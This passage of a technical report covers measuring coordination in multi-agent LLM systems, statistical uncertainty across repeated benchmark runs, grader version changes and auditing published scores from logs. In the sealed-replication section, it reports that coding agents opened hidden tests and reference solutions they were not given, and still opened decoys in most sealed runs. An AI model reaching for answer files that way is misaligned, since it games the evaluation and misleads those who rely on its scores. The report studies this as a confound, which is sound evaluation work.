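Here e_i is the *embedding* of agent i's output, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. Later in the paper, redundancy is instead the share of subtasks that more than one agent performed. These two measures can differ because two agents can do the same subtask and reach different answers.

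Similar outputs may be useful agreement or wasted repetition. If three agents calculate a company's revenue from different documents and get the same figure, the overlap is a valuable check. If they were supposed to research three companies and all researched the first, two of them wasted their effort. Outputs can also look similar because the agents filled in the same template. In the table, decentralised and independent teams have almost the same redundancy, but decentralised teams have the highest success rate and independent teams the lowest. Agreement can also do harm, as in a case described in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), where criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view.

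*Efficiency* divides success by the relative number of turns:

efficiency = success rate / (T_team / T_single)

A centralised team gets 0.463 / 3.85, or 0.120. The formula uses the same turn counts as overhead, so it adds no information beyond the success rate and the overhead. The independent team ranks first of the four, although it solved the fewest tasks. The formula also leaves out elapsed time, and agents working in parallel can take more turns and still finish sooner.

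*Error amplification* has two versions. The first compares failure rates:

task-level error amplification = (1 − success rate of team) / (1 − success rate of single agent)

The independent team fails 63.0% of tasks and the single agent fails 53.4%, so the first version of the ratio is 1.18, or 18% more failures. The second version, shown in the table, uses the tokens in the transcripts to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. Its value of 17.2 could be misread as 17 times as many failed tasks, but the ratio of failure rates can't exceed 1.87 here because the single agent already fails more than half of the tasks.

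For each measure in the table, the researchers used one value per team structure across all six benchmarks. Centralised teams therefore have the same overhead, 285%, on financial analysis, where they scored 63.1% against 34.9% for a single agent, and on a planning game, where they scored 28.2% against 56.8%. Adding the coordination measures to a statistical model barely improved its predictions of success. The model explained 36.0% of the variation in held-out results using only the language model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, and 36.3% with the measures added.

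### Silo-Bench

Silo-Bench measures something narrower, which is whether agents can combine information that no single agent holds. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, divided the data for 30 tasks, such as finding the largest number or sorting a list, among teams of 2 to 100 agents. They ran 1,620 experiments with three open-weight models and used these measures:

- *Success rate* is the share of agents that submit the correct answer.
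- *Partial correctness* is the average quality of the agents' answers, from 0 to 1.
- *Token consumption* is the team's output tokens divided by the number of rounds.
- *Communication density* is the number of messages divided by N(N − 1), the number of ordered pairs in a team of N agents.
- *Relative coordination cost* is 1 − (success rate of the team / success rate of one agent with all the data).

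Kim and colleagues and Silo-Bench both report a message "density", but Kim and colleagues divide the number of messages by the number of turns, while Silo-Bench divides it by the number of ordered pairs of agents. If three agents exchange 12 messages in 30 turns, the density is 0.4 by Kim and colleagues' definition and 2 by Silo-Bench's. Silo-Bench also counts a message each time an agent reads another agent's file, whereas Kim and colleagues leave files out.

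The number of pairs of agents grows roughly with the square of the team size, so communication density (messages per pair) can fall even as each agent communicates more. For the model DeepSeek-V3.1, density fell from 2.80 with two agents to 0.14 with 100. Multiplying density by N − 1, where N is the number of agents, gives the messages per agent, which rose from 2.8 to about 14.

Relative coordination cost has a similar problem because its baseline, the single agent's success rate, changes. On tasks of medium difficulty, the success rate of GPT-OSS-120B teams fell from 6% with 50 agents to 5% with 100, yet the metric fell from 80% to 62%, as if the larger team coordinated better. The single agent's success rate had fallen further, from 30.0% to 13.3%, because the amount of data grew with the team.

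The researchers conclude that agents often gather the right information but fail to combine it. One piece of evidence is that DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88% on partial correctness but 62% on success on the easiest tasks. This gap is weak evidence by itself, since a nearly correct answer doesn't necessarily mean that the agent had all the data. The logs provide better evidence. In 28.6% of the runs that the researchers classified, an agent had received all the data but still computed the wrong answer. In 37.2%, an agent submitted before it had heard from enough others, and in 29.9%, the agents submitted conflicting answers. Some runs had more than one of these problems.

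### Runs as networks of agents and files

Averages don't show who communicated with whom, and agents can coordinate through files without sending any messages. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) therefore turn each run's log into a network of agents and files. A message links one agent to another, a write links an agent to a file, and a read links a file to an agent. Each link records the time, the size and the number of tokens used. If one agent writes a specification and two others read it, the network shows one write and two reads.

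They applied this method to 1,902 runs of programming tasks, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. In the *distributed* task, each agent has part of a function's specification and the team must put the parts together. In the *chained* task, each agent writes one or more consecutive steps of a data-processing program. The researchers varied three things:

- the team size, from one to eight agents, with some teams of 16
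- the structure, either a *flat* team of equals or a team in which one agent's prompt names it the coordinator
- the policy on coordinating through shared files, which was forbidden, allowed or mandatory

The communication network depended on the task. In teams of eight, the average agent was in repeated contact with 5.5 of the 7 other agents on the distributed task, compared with 3.0 on the chained task. Each step in a chain mainly concerns the steps next to it, so an average of three contacts does not necessarily mean that the team is communicating too little.

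The number of messages per run on the distributed task rose from 6.1 with two agents to 71.3 with eight. Much of this growth came from agents contacting each other for the first time. On a longer chained task, the number stopped growing (47.0 with eight agents and 46.8 with 16) because agents increasingly wrote to the whole team at once.

The number of messages levels off only if a message to the whole team counts as one message. Eight agents sent 34.6 messages to named colleagues and 12.3 to everyone, which makes about 121 deliveries (34.6 + 12.3 × 7). Sixteen agents sent 12.2 to named colleagues and 34.0 to everyone, or about 522 deliveries (12.2 + 34.0 × 15). The amount of text for agents to read may therefore have kept growing.

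### Shared files and named coordinators

On the distributed task, requiring shared files cut output tokens by about 25% with four agents and 42% with eight, compared with letting teams choose. On the chained task, it raised them by about 17% and 10%. Destefanis and Aste explain that agents on the distributed task were repeating the same information in separate messages, which one file could replace. Agents on the chained task were already passing their work through files, so the requirement only added tokens.

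Output tokens are a small part of what these agents process, but the agents also used less of the cached context that they reread at each turn. For flat teams of eight on the distributed task, the total reread fell from about 10.5 million tokens per run to 6.6 million.

Naming a coordinator made no reliable difference. The researchers looked for hubs by checking whether any channel carried a disproportionate share of an agent's messages. With eight agents, they found no such channels among 1,170 on the distributed task and two among 1,077 on the chained task.

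The researchers had expected a coordinator to help most when two agents received contradictory rules. In such runs with four agents and optional files, teams with a coordinator passed 8 of 10 and flat teams passed 12 of 20, a difference that chance could easily produce. The result applies only to a coordinator created by a sentence in a prompt. The researchers did not test a system that forces all messages through a lead agent.

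A high message count does not show that agents have coordinated successfully. On an eight-step invoice program, teams of two and four agents passed nine runs out of ten, while teams of eight failed all ten. In the teams of eight, one agent was told to pass on the tax unrounded, and the next was told to round every figure once at the end. In the smaller teams, one agent wrote both steps and reconciled them. The teams of eight discussed rounding in every run without settling it, so their logs contained plenty of messages about the relevant problem.

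### What the network misses

The network has links only for file operations that go through the runtime's own tools, so an agent that reads or writes a file with a shell command leaves no link. In ten runs, an agent created the finished program that way, and the network did not show any agent writing it.

The token counts for links are estimates. The runtime reports output tokens for each turn, and a turn can include several tool calls, so Destefanis and Aste divide the total evenly among the calls. If an agent outputs 900 tokens to write one long file and request two short reads, each of the three calls is assigned 300. For messages, they estimate tokens from the length of the text. The two kinds of estimate can't be added or compared precisely, but this doesn't affect the savings of 25% and 42%, which come from the reported totals for each run.

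The network also changed when the researchers repeated the experiment. They collected the flat teams' runs twice, with identical prompts and the same model, and measured how fast messages grew with team size:

messages ∝ n^b

where n is the number of agents and b is the growth rate. If b is 1, doubling the team doubles the messages, and if b is 2, it quadruples them. On the distributed task, b was 1.76 in one collection (95% interval 1.57 to 1.96) and 2.44 in the other (2.32 to 2.57). Doubling the team would multiply messages by 3.4 according to the first and by 5.4 according to the second. On the chained task, the two collections gave 1.92 and 1.93.

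The intervals on the distributed task don't overlap because each covers only the variation within one collection. In one configuration, the average number of messages was 31.4 in one collection and 2.0 in the other. Destefanis and Aste argue that the distributed task lets agents organise themselves in different ways, while the chained task largely determines who needs to talk to whom. This explanation is plausible and fits the results, but two tasks are too few to confirm it.

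### The sealed replication

The network included file reads that had nothing to do with teamwork. Flat teams of eight read files 38.8 times per run on the distributed task, but only about 15 of those reads were of the team's own files. Most of the others were of the hidden tests, the reference solution or files from other runs. Counting every read as coordination would have more than doubled the true figure.

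No prompt mentioned the hidden tests or the reference solution, but the agents could reach them from their working folder. Across the main collection, agents opened the hidden tests in 234 runs and the reference solution in 77. This could have affected the success rates and the messages, since an agent that has the answer has less need to ask other agents.

The researchers therefore did another 244 runs with eight agents on the distributed task. They moved the real files out of reach and put harmless decoys in their place. At least one agent still opened the decoy for the hidden tests in 80% of the runs.

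The two main findings held. Coordinator and flat teams again had similar success rates when they received contradictory rules:

| Shared files | Flat teams | Coordinator teams |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 20 of 30 | 21 of 32 |
| Allowed | 26 of 31 | 23 of 31 |
| Mandatory | 23 of 30 | 25 of 30 |

In the main collection, when files were forbidden, flat teams succeeded 20 times out of 20 and coordinator teams 6 times out of 10. That gap disappeared in the sealed runs. Shared files again replaced most messages when teams were required to use them, and on the tasks with contradictory rules, messages fell from 134 to 26 per run.

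The replication used only teams of eight on one task, so it couldn't test the growth rates or the chained task. The seal was also incomplete, because the log would not have recorded an agent reading the real files through the shell.

### A noise floor for coordination

If the same team can behave so differently on two occasions, a small gain from a new way of coordinating may be chance. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy found this out while comparing two ways of passing on warnings about failed actions. In their test, Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted 100 τ²-bench shop tasks twice each. After a failed first attempt, the harness stored the last three tool calls for use in the second. The study had three setups:

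- *Pull* adds a summary of the stored calls to the agent's instructions.
- *Intercept* adds a warning to a tool's response when the agent repeats a stored call with the same arguments.
- *No coordination* ignores the store.

The store is empty during the first attempt, so all three setups should have performed alike. But of the 100 tasks, pull passed 62, no coordination passed 54 and intercept passed 44. The 18-point gap between pull and intercept was statistically significant even after correcting for three comparisons (p = 0.012). When the researchers reran the same tasks, intercept led by 3 points.

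Pull's code ran on every turn, although it returned the instructions unchanged, so pull and intercept were not perfectly matched. Intercept and no coordination were better matched. Their scores differed by 10 points in the first round and 0 in the second, for an average gap of 5 points (95% interval −2 to +12). Even in the second round, when their scores were equal, the two setups had different results on 26 of the 100 tasks.

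The researchers call the range of such gaps a *noise floor*. Part of the variation arises because the model provider offers no way to repeat the random choices behind each response.

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy propose *coordination-active pass^k* to separate this noise from the effect of the warnings. It includes only cases where the coordination mechanism could affect the result. With two attempts per task, it is the pass rate on second attempts at tasks whose first attempt failed. The ordinary pass rate over both attempts was 58% for pull and 49% for intercept, but all three setups passed 54% of the second attempts that followed a failure. The whole 9-point gap therefore came from first attempts, when there were no warnings to give.

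On the 29 tasks that both pull and intercept had failed at first, each passed 28% the second time. In similar comparisons with no coordination, pull passed 14% and no coordination passed 29%, while intercept passed 20% and no coordination passed 34%. These samples are too small to show that the warnings did harm, since results differed on only 8 tasks in the pull comparison and 17 in the intercept comparison.

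The new measure covers only tasks the agent has already failed, which are harder than average. In this experiment, warnings also passed between successive attempts by one agent, so the results don't show how agents working at the same time would use them.

### Ten published gains

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy compare their noise floor with ten gains reported in eight papers on multi-agent systems. Seven of the gains are below 12 points, the upper end of the interval for the better-matched pair. One is between 12 and 15 points, and two are above 15.

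This comparison can't show that the seven smaller gains are due to chance. The noise floor comes from one small model on one set of shop tasks, while the published gains come from other models and tasks and use different units, including a text-similarity score and a rating of software quality. The floor varied even within the study. In tests with 30 tasks each, gaps on first attempts were about 0 points for the same small model on airline tasks, but ranged from 3 to 20 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on shop tasks. A study with more tasks could also reliably detect a gain smaller than 12 points.

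The paper presents the comparison only as motivation, though its abstract repeats the count of seven in ten. The comparison is a good reason to repeat each of those experiments with its own model and benchmark, but it gives no estimate of how many of the gains would reappear.

### MAST

Counts of messages and reads do not show what went wrong in a team of agents. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues developed the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) to label failures from transcripts. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes MAST's 14 types of failure, which fall into three categories.

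| Category | What goes wrong | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | Agents violate their task or role, or have no condition for stopping | Repeating a step, losing the conversation history |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Agents fail to work together | Withholding information, ignoring another agent's input |
| Task verification | Checks of the result are missing or wrong | Approving an incorrect answer |

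According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a language model labelled the MAST dataset's 1,642 transcripts, which come from seven agent frameworks. Kim and colleagues cite a high Cohen's kappa of 0.88 for MAST. Agreement between annotators shows that people can apply the categories consistently, but it does not measure the accuracy of the language model that labelled the full dataset.

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy cite MAST for the claim that coordination breakdowns are the largest category of failure, at 36.94%. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same categories to its agents' runs and reports 44.2% for system design, 32.3% for inter-agent misalignment and 23.5% for verification. Coordination accounts for about a third of failures in both, but the second result shows that it is not always the largest category.

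Even a third may overstate the role of coordination. *LumiMAS* (2025) lists drifting away from the task and acting against one's own stated reasoning as inter-agent failures, but a single agent working alone can do both. The labels also don't establish what caused a run to fail. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, the label for incorrect verification applied to 94% of failed runs with GPT-OSS-120B, but also to 50% of successful ones.

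MAST also fits some teams better than others. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that MAST's categories come from systems in which agents share a workspace and a program that directs them. Some of the failures it covers, such as losing a shared conversation history, do not arise when each agent keeps its own records. A lower rate of these failures in a system with separate records would not mean that its agents coordinated better.

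### What a coordination claim should report

A paper or company that claims a benefit from coordination should give readers enough information to rule out the other explanations. At a minimum, it should report:

- the result of a single agent with the same model, tools and token budget
- the result of the same team with the coordination mechanism switched off
- the raw numbers of turns, messages, deliveries, file reads and tokens, with a definition of each, so that readers can recalculate any ratio
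- how often the mechanism had anything to pass on, how often agents used it, and the pass rate in those cases
- the gap between two setups that should behave alike, measured on the same model and tasks
- the results of separate collections, along with any actions the log cannot capture

Smaller gains also take more task runs to detect. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy estimate that reliably detecting a 10-point gain on the shop tasks takes about 250 pairs of runs, and a 5-point gain about 1,000. The benchmark has 114 public tasks, so detecting even a 10-point gain would require running the whole set three times under each setup.

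Suppose a developer adds shared notes to a team of agents, and the number of tasks it passes rises from 50 to 56 out of 100. According to the log, the notes were empty throughout 70 of the tasks. Passes rose from 41 to 47 on those 70 and stayed at 9 on the other 30, so the information in the notes cannot explain the gain.

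## Comparing scores across repeated runs and software versions

A rise from 50 to 56 passes can come from chance alone. Before looking for a cause, an evaluator can estimate how large chance differences tend to be.

### The margin of error on one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger set of similar tasks. The score then estimates the agent's pass rate on the whole set. With one run per task, its *standard error*, the typical size of the chance error, is

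standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the pass rate and n is the number of tasks. For 50 tasks and a pass rate of 50%, this is √(0.25 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, which is about 14 points.

| Tasks, each run once | Standard error at 50% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | ±13.9 points |
| 100 | 5.0 | ±9.8 |
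| 500 | 2.2 | ±4.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | ±3.1 |

o4-mini leads HAL's airline table with a score of 56%, but the confidence interval for that score runs from 42% to 70%. Halving that interval would take four times as many tasks. Anthropic's advice to doubt gaps below 3 points concerned hardware settings, and on a benchmark this small, much larger gaps also warrant doubt.

Inspect Evals, a collection of benchmarks for the Inspect framework, reports standard errors with its scores. GPT-5 scored 58.0% on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, with a standard error of 7.1 points. The benchmark's leaderboard lists 62.5%. The two tests had different message limits, but the 4.5-point gap is too small to show that the limit mattered.

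### Why repeating tasks does not replace adding them

The margin of error has two sources. Another sample of tasks might have been easier or harder, and the same agent might have done better or worse on another attempt at the same tasks. If the evaluator runs each task K times and averages the results, Miller's formula becomes

variance of the score = (variance between tasks + variance within a task / K) / n

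The standard error is the square root of this variance. Repeating runs reduces only the part of the variance divided by K. In Miller's example, the agent's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks. The variance between tasks is then 1/12 and the average variance within a task is 1/6, which gives the following intervals.

| Design | Total runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, once each | 50 | ±13.9 points |
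| 50 tasks, five times each | 250 | ±9.5 |
| 50 tasks, any number of times | unlimited | never below ±8.0 |
| 250 tasks, once each | 250 | ±6.2 |

The correct method for the 50 repeated tasks is to average the runs of each task first, then calculate the standard error from the 50 averages. Putting all 250 results into the simple formula would give ±6.2 points, but that wrongly treats them as results from 250 different tasks.

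A *bootstrap* gives a similar interval by simulation. The program draws 50 tasks at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, keeps all the runs of each task it draws and recalculates the score. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library with routines for this kind of analysis.

Variation between tasks does not matter if nobody intends to generalise beyond them. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are all public. Repeated runs are enough for a developer who only wants to know whether a new release still handles the same 50 cases, but an airline that wants to know how an agent will treat next month's customers needs more tasks.

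### How much repeated runs differ

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores vary between runs on SWE-bench Verified. The study tested twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next token), running each one ten times on all 500 tasks. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination.

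Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. In principle the model then always picks the most likely token, but small rounding differences in the provider's hardware can still change which token that is. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the agent wrote identical text for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In one run the agent searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole folder and solved the task.

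A temperature of zero can also change what the test measures. DeepSWE-preview's score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% with the simpler scaffold, and the model's variation between passes stayed the same. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores.

Newer models vary too. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. They used GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general assistants, and the 26 TAU-bench Airline tasks that an earlier audit had verified. They calculate the consistency of an agent's outcomes as

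outcome consistency = mean over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of a task's runs that passed. A task with five passes or five failures scores 1, one with four passes scores 0.36, and one with three passes scores 0.04. In the current results on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the 15 agents score between 0.55 and 0.87.

Consistency scores are easier to interpret as a *flip rate*, the share of tasks that pass in one run and fail in another. With K runs per task, the average flip rate between two runs is (1 − consistency) / 2 × K / (K − 1). At K = 5, an agent with a consistency of 0.87 gets a different result on about 8% of tasks on a rerun, and an agent at 0.55 on about 28%. Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy had risen much faster than reliability over 24 months of model releases. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

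The more times an agent attempts a task, the more likely its results are to be mixed. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) tested an agent built on GPT-5 ten times per task. The agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks but every time on only about 36%, so on about 42% of tasks it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

The overall score can stay steady while results on individual tasks change, because new passes offset new failures. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five identical runs of the model GLM-5.1, in which 16 of 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others. The standard deviation of the overall score was only 0.94 on a 100-point scale.

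To choose the number of runs, an evaluator can use an approximation from *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026):

runs per agent ≈ 16 × (standard deviation between runs / gap)²

When the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, the median in Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, each agent needs 9 runs of the whole benchmark for an 80% chance of detecting a real 2-point gap at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 1-point gap takes 36 runs per agent. Scores vary more on a small benchmark. With 50 tasks and Miller's even spread of difficulty, the standard deviation between runs is 5.8 points, so detecting a 5-point gap takes about 21 runs per agent. The result would still apply only to those 50 tasks.

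### Comparing agents task by task

When two agents attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can compare their results on each task as well as their totals. For example, the totals might be 30 of 50 tasks passed for agent A and 23 for agent B.

| | B passed | B failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passed | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| A failed | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| Total | 23 | 27 | 50 |

Agent A leads by 14 points. If the two agents had taken separate tests, the standard error of that gap would be √(7.0² + 7.0²), or about 10 points. The 95% interval would then run from −5 to +33, so chance could easily explain the lead.

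When both agents run the same 50 tasks, the calculation uses the difference between their results on each task, which is +1 for the eight tasks that only A passed, −1 for the one that only B passed, and 0 for the rest. The standard error of the mean difference is 5.7 points, which gives an interval of +3 to +25. *McNemar's exact test* uses only the nine tasks that one agent passed and the other failed. If the agents were equally good, either one would be equally likely to pass each of these tasks, and a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1, in either direction, would occur about 4% of the time.

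Some tasks are hard for every agent, and pairing scores by task removes that shared difficulty from the comparison. *UserSWE* (2026) gave 11 coding agents the same 72 tasks. On its main measure, the standard deviation was 0.283 across tasks and 0.073 across agents.

Once scores are paired by task, most of the remaining uncertainty usually comes from variation between runs, so repeating the tasks becomes more useful. Wang estimates that the smallest significant gap between two models scoring near 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, is 11 points without pairing or repetition, 8 with either one alone, and 2 to 4 with both.

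A paired comparison requires each agent's result on every task, which a leaderboard with only totals does not provide. Comparing many agents also requires a correction for the number of tests. Eleven agents form 55 pairs, and even if all the agents were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about three "significant" differences on average.

### Switching the scaffold against running it again

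Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, used flip rates to test whether the software around a model affects its coding results. They compared Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, which they call harnesses and this report calls scaffolds. They ran seven models in all three on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and repeated many of the runs without changing anything.

| What changed between two runs | Median share of tasks that flipped |
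|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
| The scaffold | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

The scaffold could still have an effect when flip rates are equal, because the flips could all favour one side. Liu and Han therefore checked whether each scaffold kept winning the same tasks. In comparisons with two of the models, there were 12 cases where two scaffolds got different results on the same task in both rounds. The same scaffold won both rounds in 5 of these cases and the winner changed in 7, about what chance would produce. On a larger set of 445 tasks, eight of twelve differences between two scaffolds were reliably smaller than 5 points.

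Some differences between scaffolds were real, but their direction depended on the model. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B, probably because it does not continue a response that reaches the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, it scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent over two runs. A scaffold's advantage with one model is therefore poor evidence that it will have an advantage with another.

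The study also shows that a single run can be misleading even with hundreds of tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent trailed OpenCode by a statistically significant 3.4 points. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

Small benchmarks can have too few tasks to reliably detect a difference between agents. McNemar's test cannot reach significance with fewer than six disagreements, even if all of them favour the same agent, and two runs on the 45 hard tasks disagreed on about six. Two agents that disagree on 14% of tasks, the rate Liu and Han used, can differ by at most 14 percentage points. A test on fewer than 55 tasks, such as the 50 in TAU-bench Airline, would miss even that difference more than one time in five.

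The easiest way to avoid mistaking random variation for a real change is to rerun the unchanged agent. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports such a rerun on the shop tasks of τ²-bench, three days after the first run. The average success rate was the same in both runs, but the 95% interval for the change extended about 7 points in either direction. This suggests that one comparison is not enough to establish a gain of a few points on those tasks.

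### Reporting both kinds of uncertainty

A results table should label the standard deviation between runs and the confidence interval over tasks separately, because they measure different things. *DeltaScience* (2026) reports both for 65 scientific tasks with five runs each. It also gives paired intervals for all 55 pairs of configurations, 45 of which showed a clear difference.

For the two agents above, a useful report would state:

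- 50 tasks, one run each, with 60% for A and 46% for B, and an interval of about ±14 points on each score
- a paired difference of 14 points, with an interval of 3 to 25
- 8 tasks that only A passed and 1 that only B passed
- the flip rate when each agent runs again unchanged, or a plain statement that nobody has measured it

With repeated runs, the report should also give the number of runs per task and the standard deviation of the total score between passes.

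### When the scoring software changes

All these intervals assume that the same software scored both agents. A change to that software can change a score even when the runs stay the same, as happened with Princeton's consistency measure. The original formula divided the variation among a task's runs by the largest variation possible at that pass rate and subtracted the result from 1, but it estimated the two variations in slightly different ways. For a task with four passes in five runs, it gave 1 − 0.20/0.16 = −0.25, which the program replaced with 0. Every task with mixed results therefore scored 0, the score for complete inconsistency. Four outside readers reported the mistake, and the corrected formula gives the task with four passes a score of 0.36.

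Graders change in the same way. τ²-bench has a command for *re-grading*, which scores stored transcripts again with newer code or task data so that old and new results stay comparable. Liu ran public transcripts through four versions of the software and found three changes that altered scores, each by a different mechanism.

Release 1.0.1 corrected the grading code. Its developers announced that banking scores from before and after the release were not comparable, and that the code fixes could only raise scores. In the transcripts that Liu re-graded, no pass became a failure. Rankings can still change, because an agent with more wrongly failed runs gains more from the correction. Among the 17 submissions on the leaderboard, 4 of the 136 pairs switched order, and Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

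Release 1.0.0 changed what counted as a correct result in 14 of the 50 airline tasks, but left the database and the airline's policy unchanged. For example, if a new reference solution no longer cancels a ticket, an agent that cancelled it would now fail, and one that refused would now pass. The release notes listed the task fixes but did not warn that new scores might not be comparable with older ones. Liu regraded 800 older runs by four models under the new criteria, and 77 grades changed, some to a pass and some to a fail. The changes in the models' scores ranged from −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped ranks.

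**Telecom.** Here the re-grading command itself made the mistake. Some telecom runs use a *solo mode*, in which there is no simulated customer and the agent operates the customer's tools as well as its own. The error developed in four steps:

1. The command recognised solo mode by looking for one particular agent name. Four files came from a closely related agent with a different name, so the command treated them as ordinary runs.
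2. It built the replay environment without the customer's tools.
3. When it replayed an action with one of those tools, such as changing a phone setting, the environment answered that the tool did not exist and left the phone as it was.
4. Release 1.0.1 had made replay more lenient, so the command printed a warning for each failed call and carried on. The grader then judged a phone that had never received the agent's changes.

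The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, with the largest drop from 99% to 17%. The command did not stop with an error and printed the new scores in the usual form. A file from the solo agent that the command did recognise kept its original score, which confirmed the cause. A volunteer had submitted a fix, but the maintainers had not merged it by 3 November 2026.

The re-grade changed 77 airline grades, about 10% of the total. An ordinary rerun flips a similar share, but repeating the re-grade would change the same 77 again. The changes therefore reflect a bias between two versions of the test, which a confidence interval does not account for.

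### Finding the cause of a version change

A new release can change the grading code and the task data together. To separate their effects, the evaluator grades the same transcripts with every combination of old and new code and data.

| | Old task data | New task data |
|---|---|---|
| Old grading code | 50% (the published score) | 50% |
| New grading code | 57% | 57% |

Here the code caused the whole change. If the scores differed only between the columns, the data would be responsible. If only the bottom right score differed, the cause would be an interaction between the new code and the new data. Liu used this method to show that the banking changes came entirely from the code. However, an old file may not load in a new version, and only five of the banking files worked with all the versions Liu tested.

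The following procedure would have caught or explained all three changes.

1. Store the exact build of the grading code and the version of the task data with every score. The name of the benchmark is not enough, since all three changes happened within τ²-bench.
2. Re-grade a sample of old transcripts with the old version first. If this does not reproduce the published grades, some other setting has changed. As a check on the new version, Liu's banking score for Claude Opus 4.5 matched the official one, 24.74%.
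3. Grade the transcripts with all four combinations of code and data.
4. Publish every grade that changed, task by task and in both directions, along with the old and new rankings. An average can conceal most of the changes, since a model that gains 12 passes and loses 10 appears to have moved by only 2.
5. During replay, compare each tool result with the one stored in the transcript. If the share that differ exceeds a limit set in advance, stop without printing a score. In the telecom files, every call to a customer's tool would have failed this check. A proposed change to τ²-bench would count the mismatches and let users set such a limit, but it was also waiting for approval in November.
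6. Keep results from incompatible versions in separate tables. Since release 2.0.0, τ²-bench has shown its 1.x and 2.0 results on separate tabs, with a warning against comparing them.

The last rule also applies to copies of a benchmark in other frameworks. Inspect Evals warns that its banking results are not directly comparable with the official leaderboard, because its agents have different tools for searching the bank's documents. Re-grading cannot correct for this, since an agent with different search tools might have found different information and acted on it. A fair comparison would require new runs with the same tools.

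## Auditing a published result from its logs

If the evaluator has released the logs, an outsider who doubts a published score can *audit* it, which means recomputing the score from the logs and comparing the two figures. The outsider often cannot rerun the agents, because new runs cost money and the provider may have withdrawn the model. Even if they could, the new score would differ somewhat by chance.

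An auditor has to calculate the published number independently of the evaluator's code because, as Liu points out, rerunning that code reproduces any error in it.

Liu's audit of HAL and τ²-bench, published in November 2026, found the doubled costs, the ungraded runs, the grader's actions in agents' records and the faulty telecom re-grade. Liu completed it in a few days without running any agents or calling any models. The procedure below is based on that audit and adds a step for reading transcripts.

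| Step | What to do | What a fault looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Save the published table and obtain the logs, code and versions behind it | A row has no log, or the release names a benchmark but no version |
| 2 | Recompute each headline number from the lowest-level records | The number differs, or matches only under a rule that makes no sense |
| 3 | Count the runs that reached the grader | Zeros with no sign that the grader ran |
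| 4 | Divide token usage over all spans by usage over root spans | A ratio above 1, and especially a ratio of exactly 2 |
| 5 | Separate the agent's actions from everyone else's | Actions that the model never requested |
| 6 | Replay the agent's actions and grade the result | Grades that do not recur, or tool results that differ from the stored ones |
| 7 | Read a random sample and a targeted sample of transcripts | A pass without the work, or a fail with the work done |
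| 8 | Report the findings to the maintainers | They cannot reproduce the finding, so the error may be the auditor's |

### Obtaining the logs, code and versions

Leaderboards change, so the auditor should first save a dated copy of the rows being audited. The logs should record each model call and tool result, because a summary file may already contain the error.

HAL publishes 380 encrypted log archives and a script that decrypts them with a fixed passphrase. Liu decrypted the 138 archives for TAU-bench Airline, CORE-Bench Hard and ScienceAgentBench, and used archives from two more benchmarks for the cost analysis. For τ²-bench, Liu used the public leaderboard and the transcript files in the project's code repository.

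Liu installed the exact version of TAU-bench's code that HAL's setup instructions specify, but HAL had installed its agents from a modified copy with different reference solutions for three of the 50 airline tasks. Three tasks are worth 6 points on one pass through the benchmark. Each stored record includes the reference solution that HAL used, so Liu graded every run against both versions, and the overall figures were the same.

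### Recomputing the published numbers

The auditor checks an accuracy figure by counting the grades in the log. For example, the log behind o4-mini's 56% on the airline leaderboard should contain 50 runs and 28 passes. To check a cost figure, the auditor adds up the tokens in each model call and applies the prices that the evaluator used.

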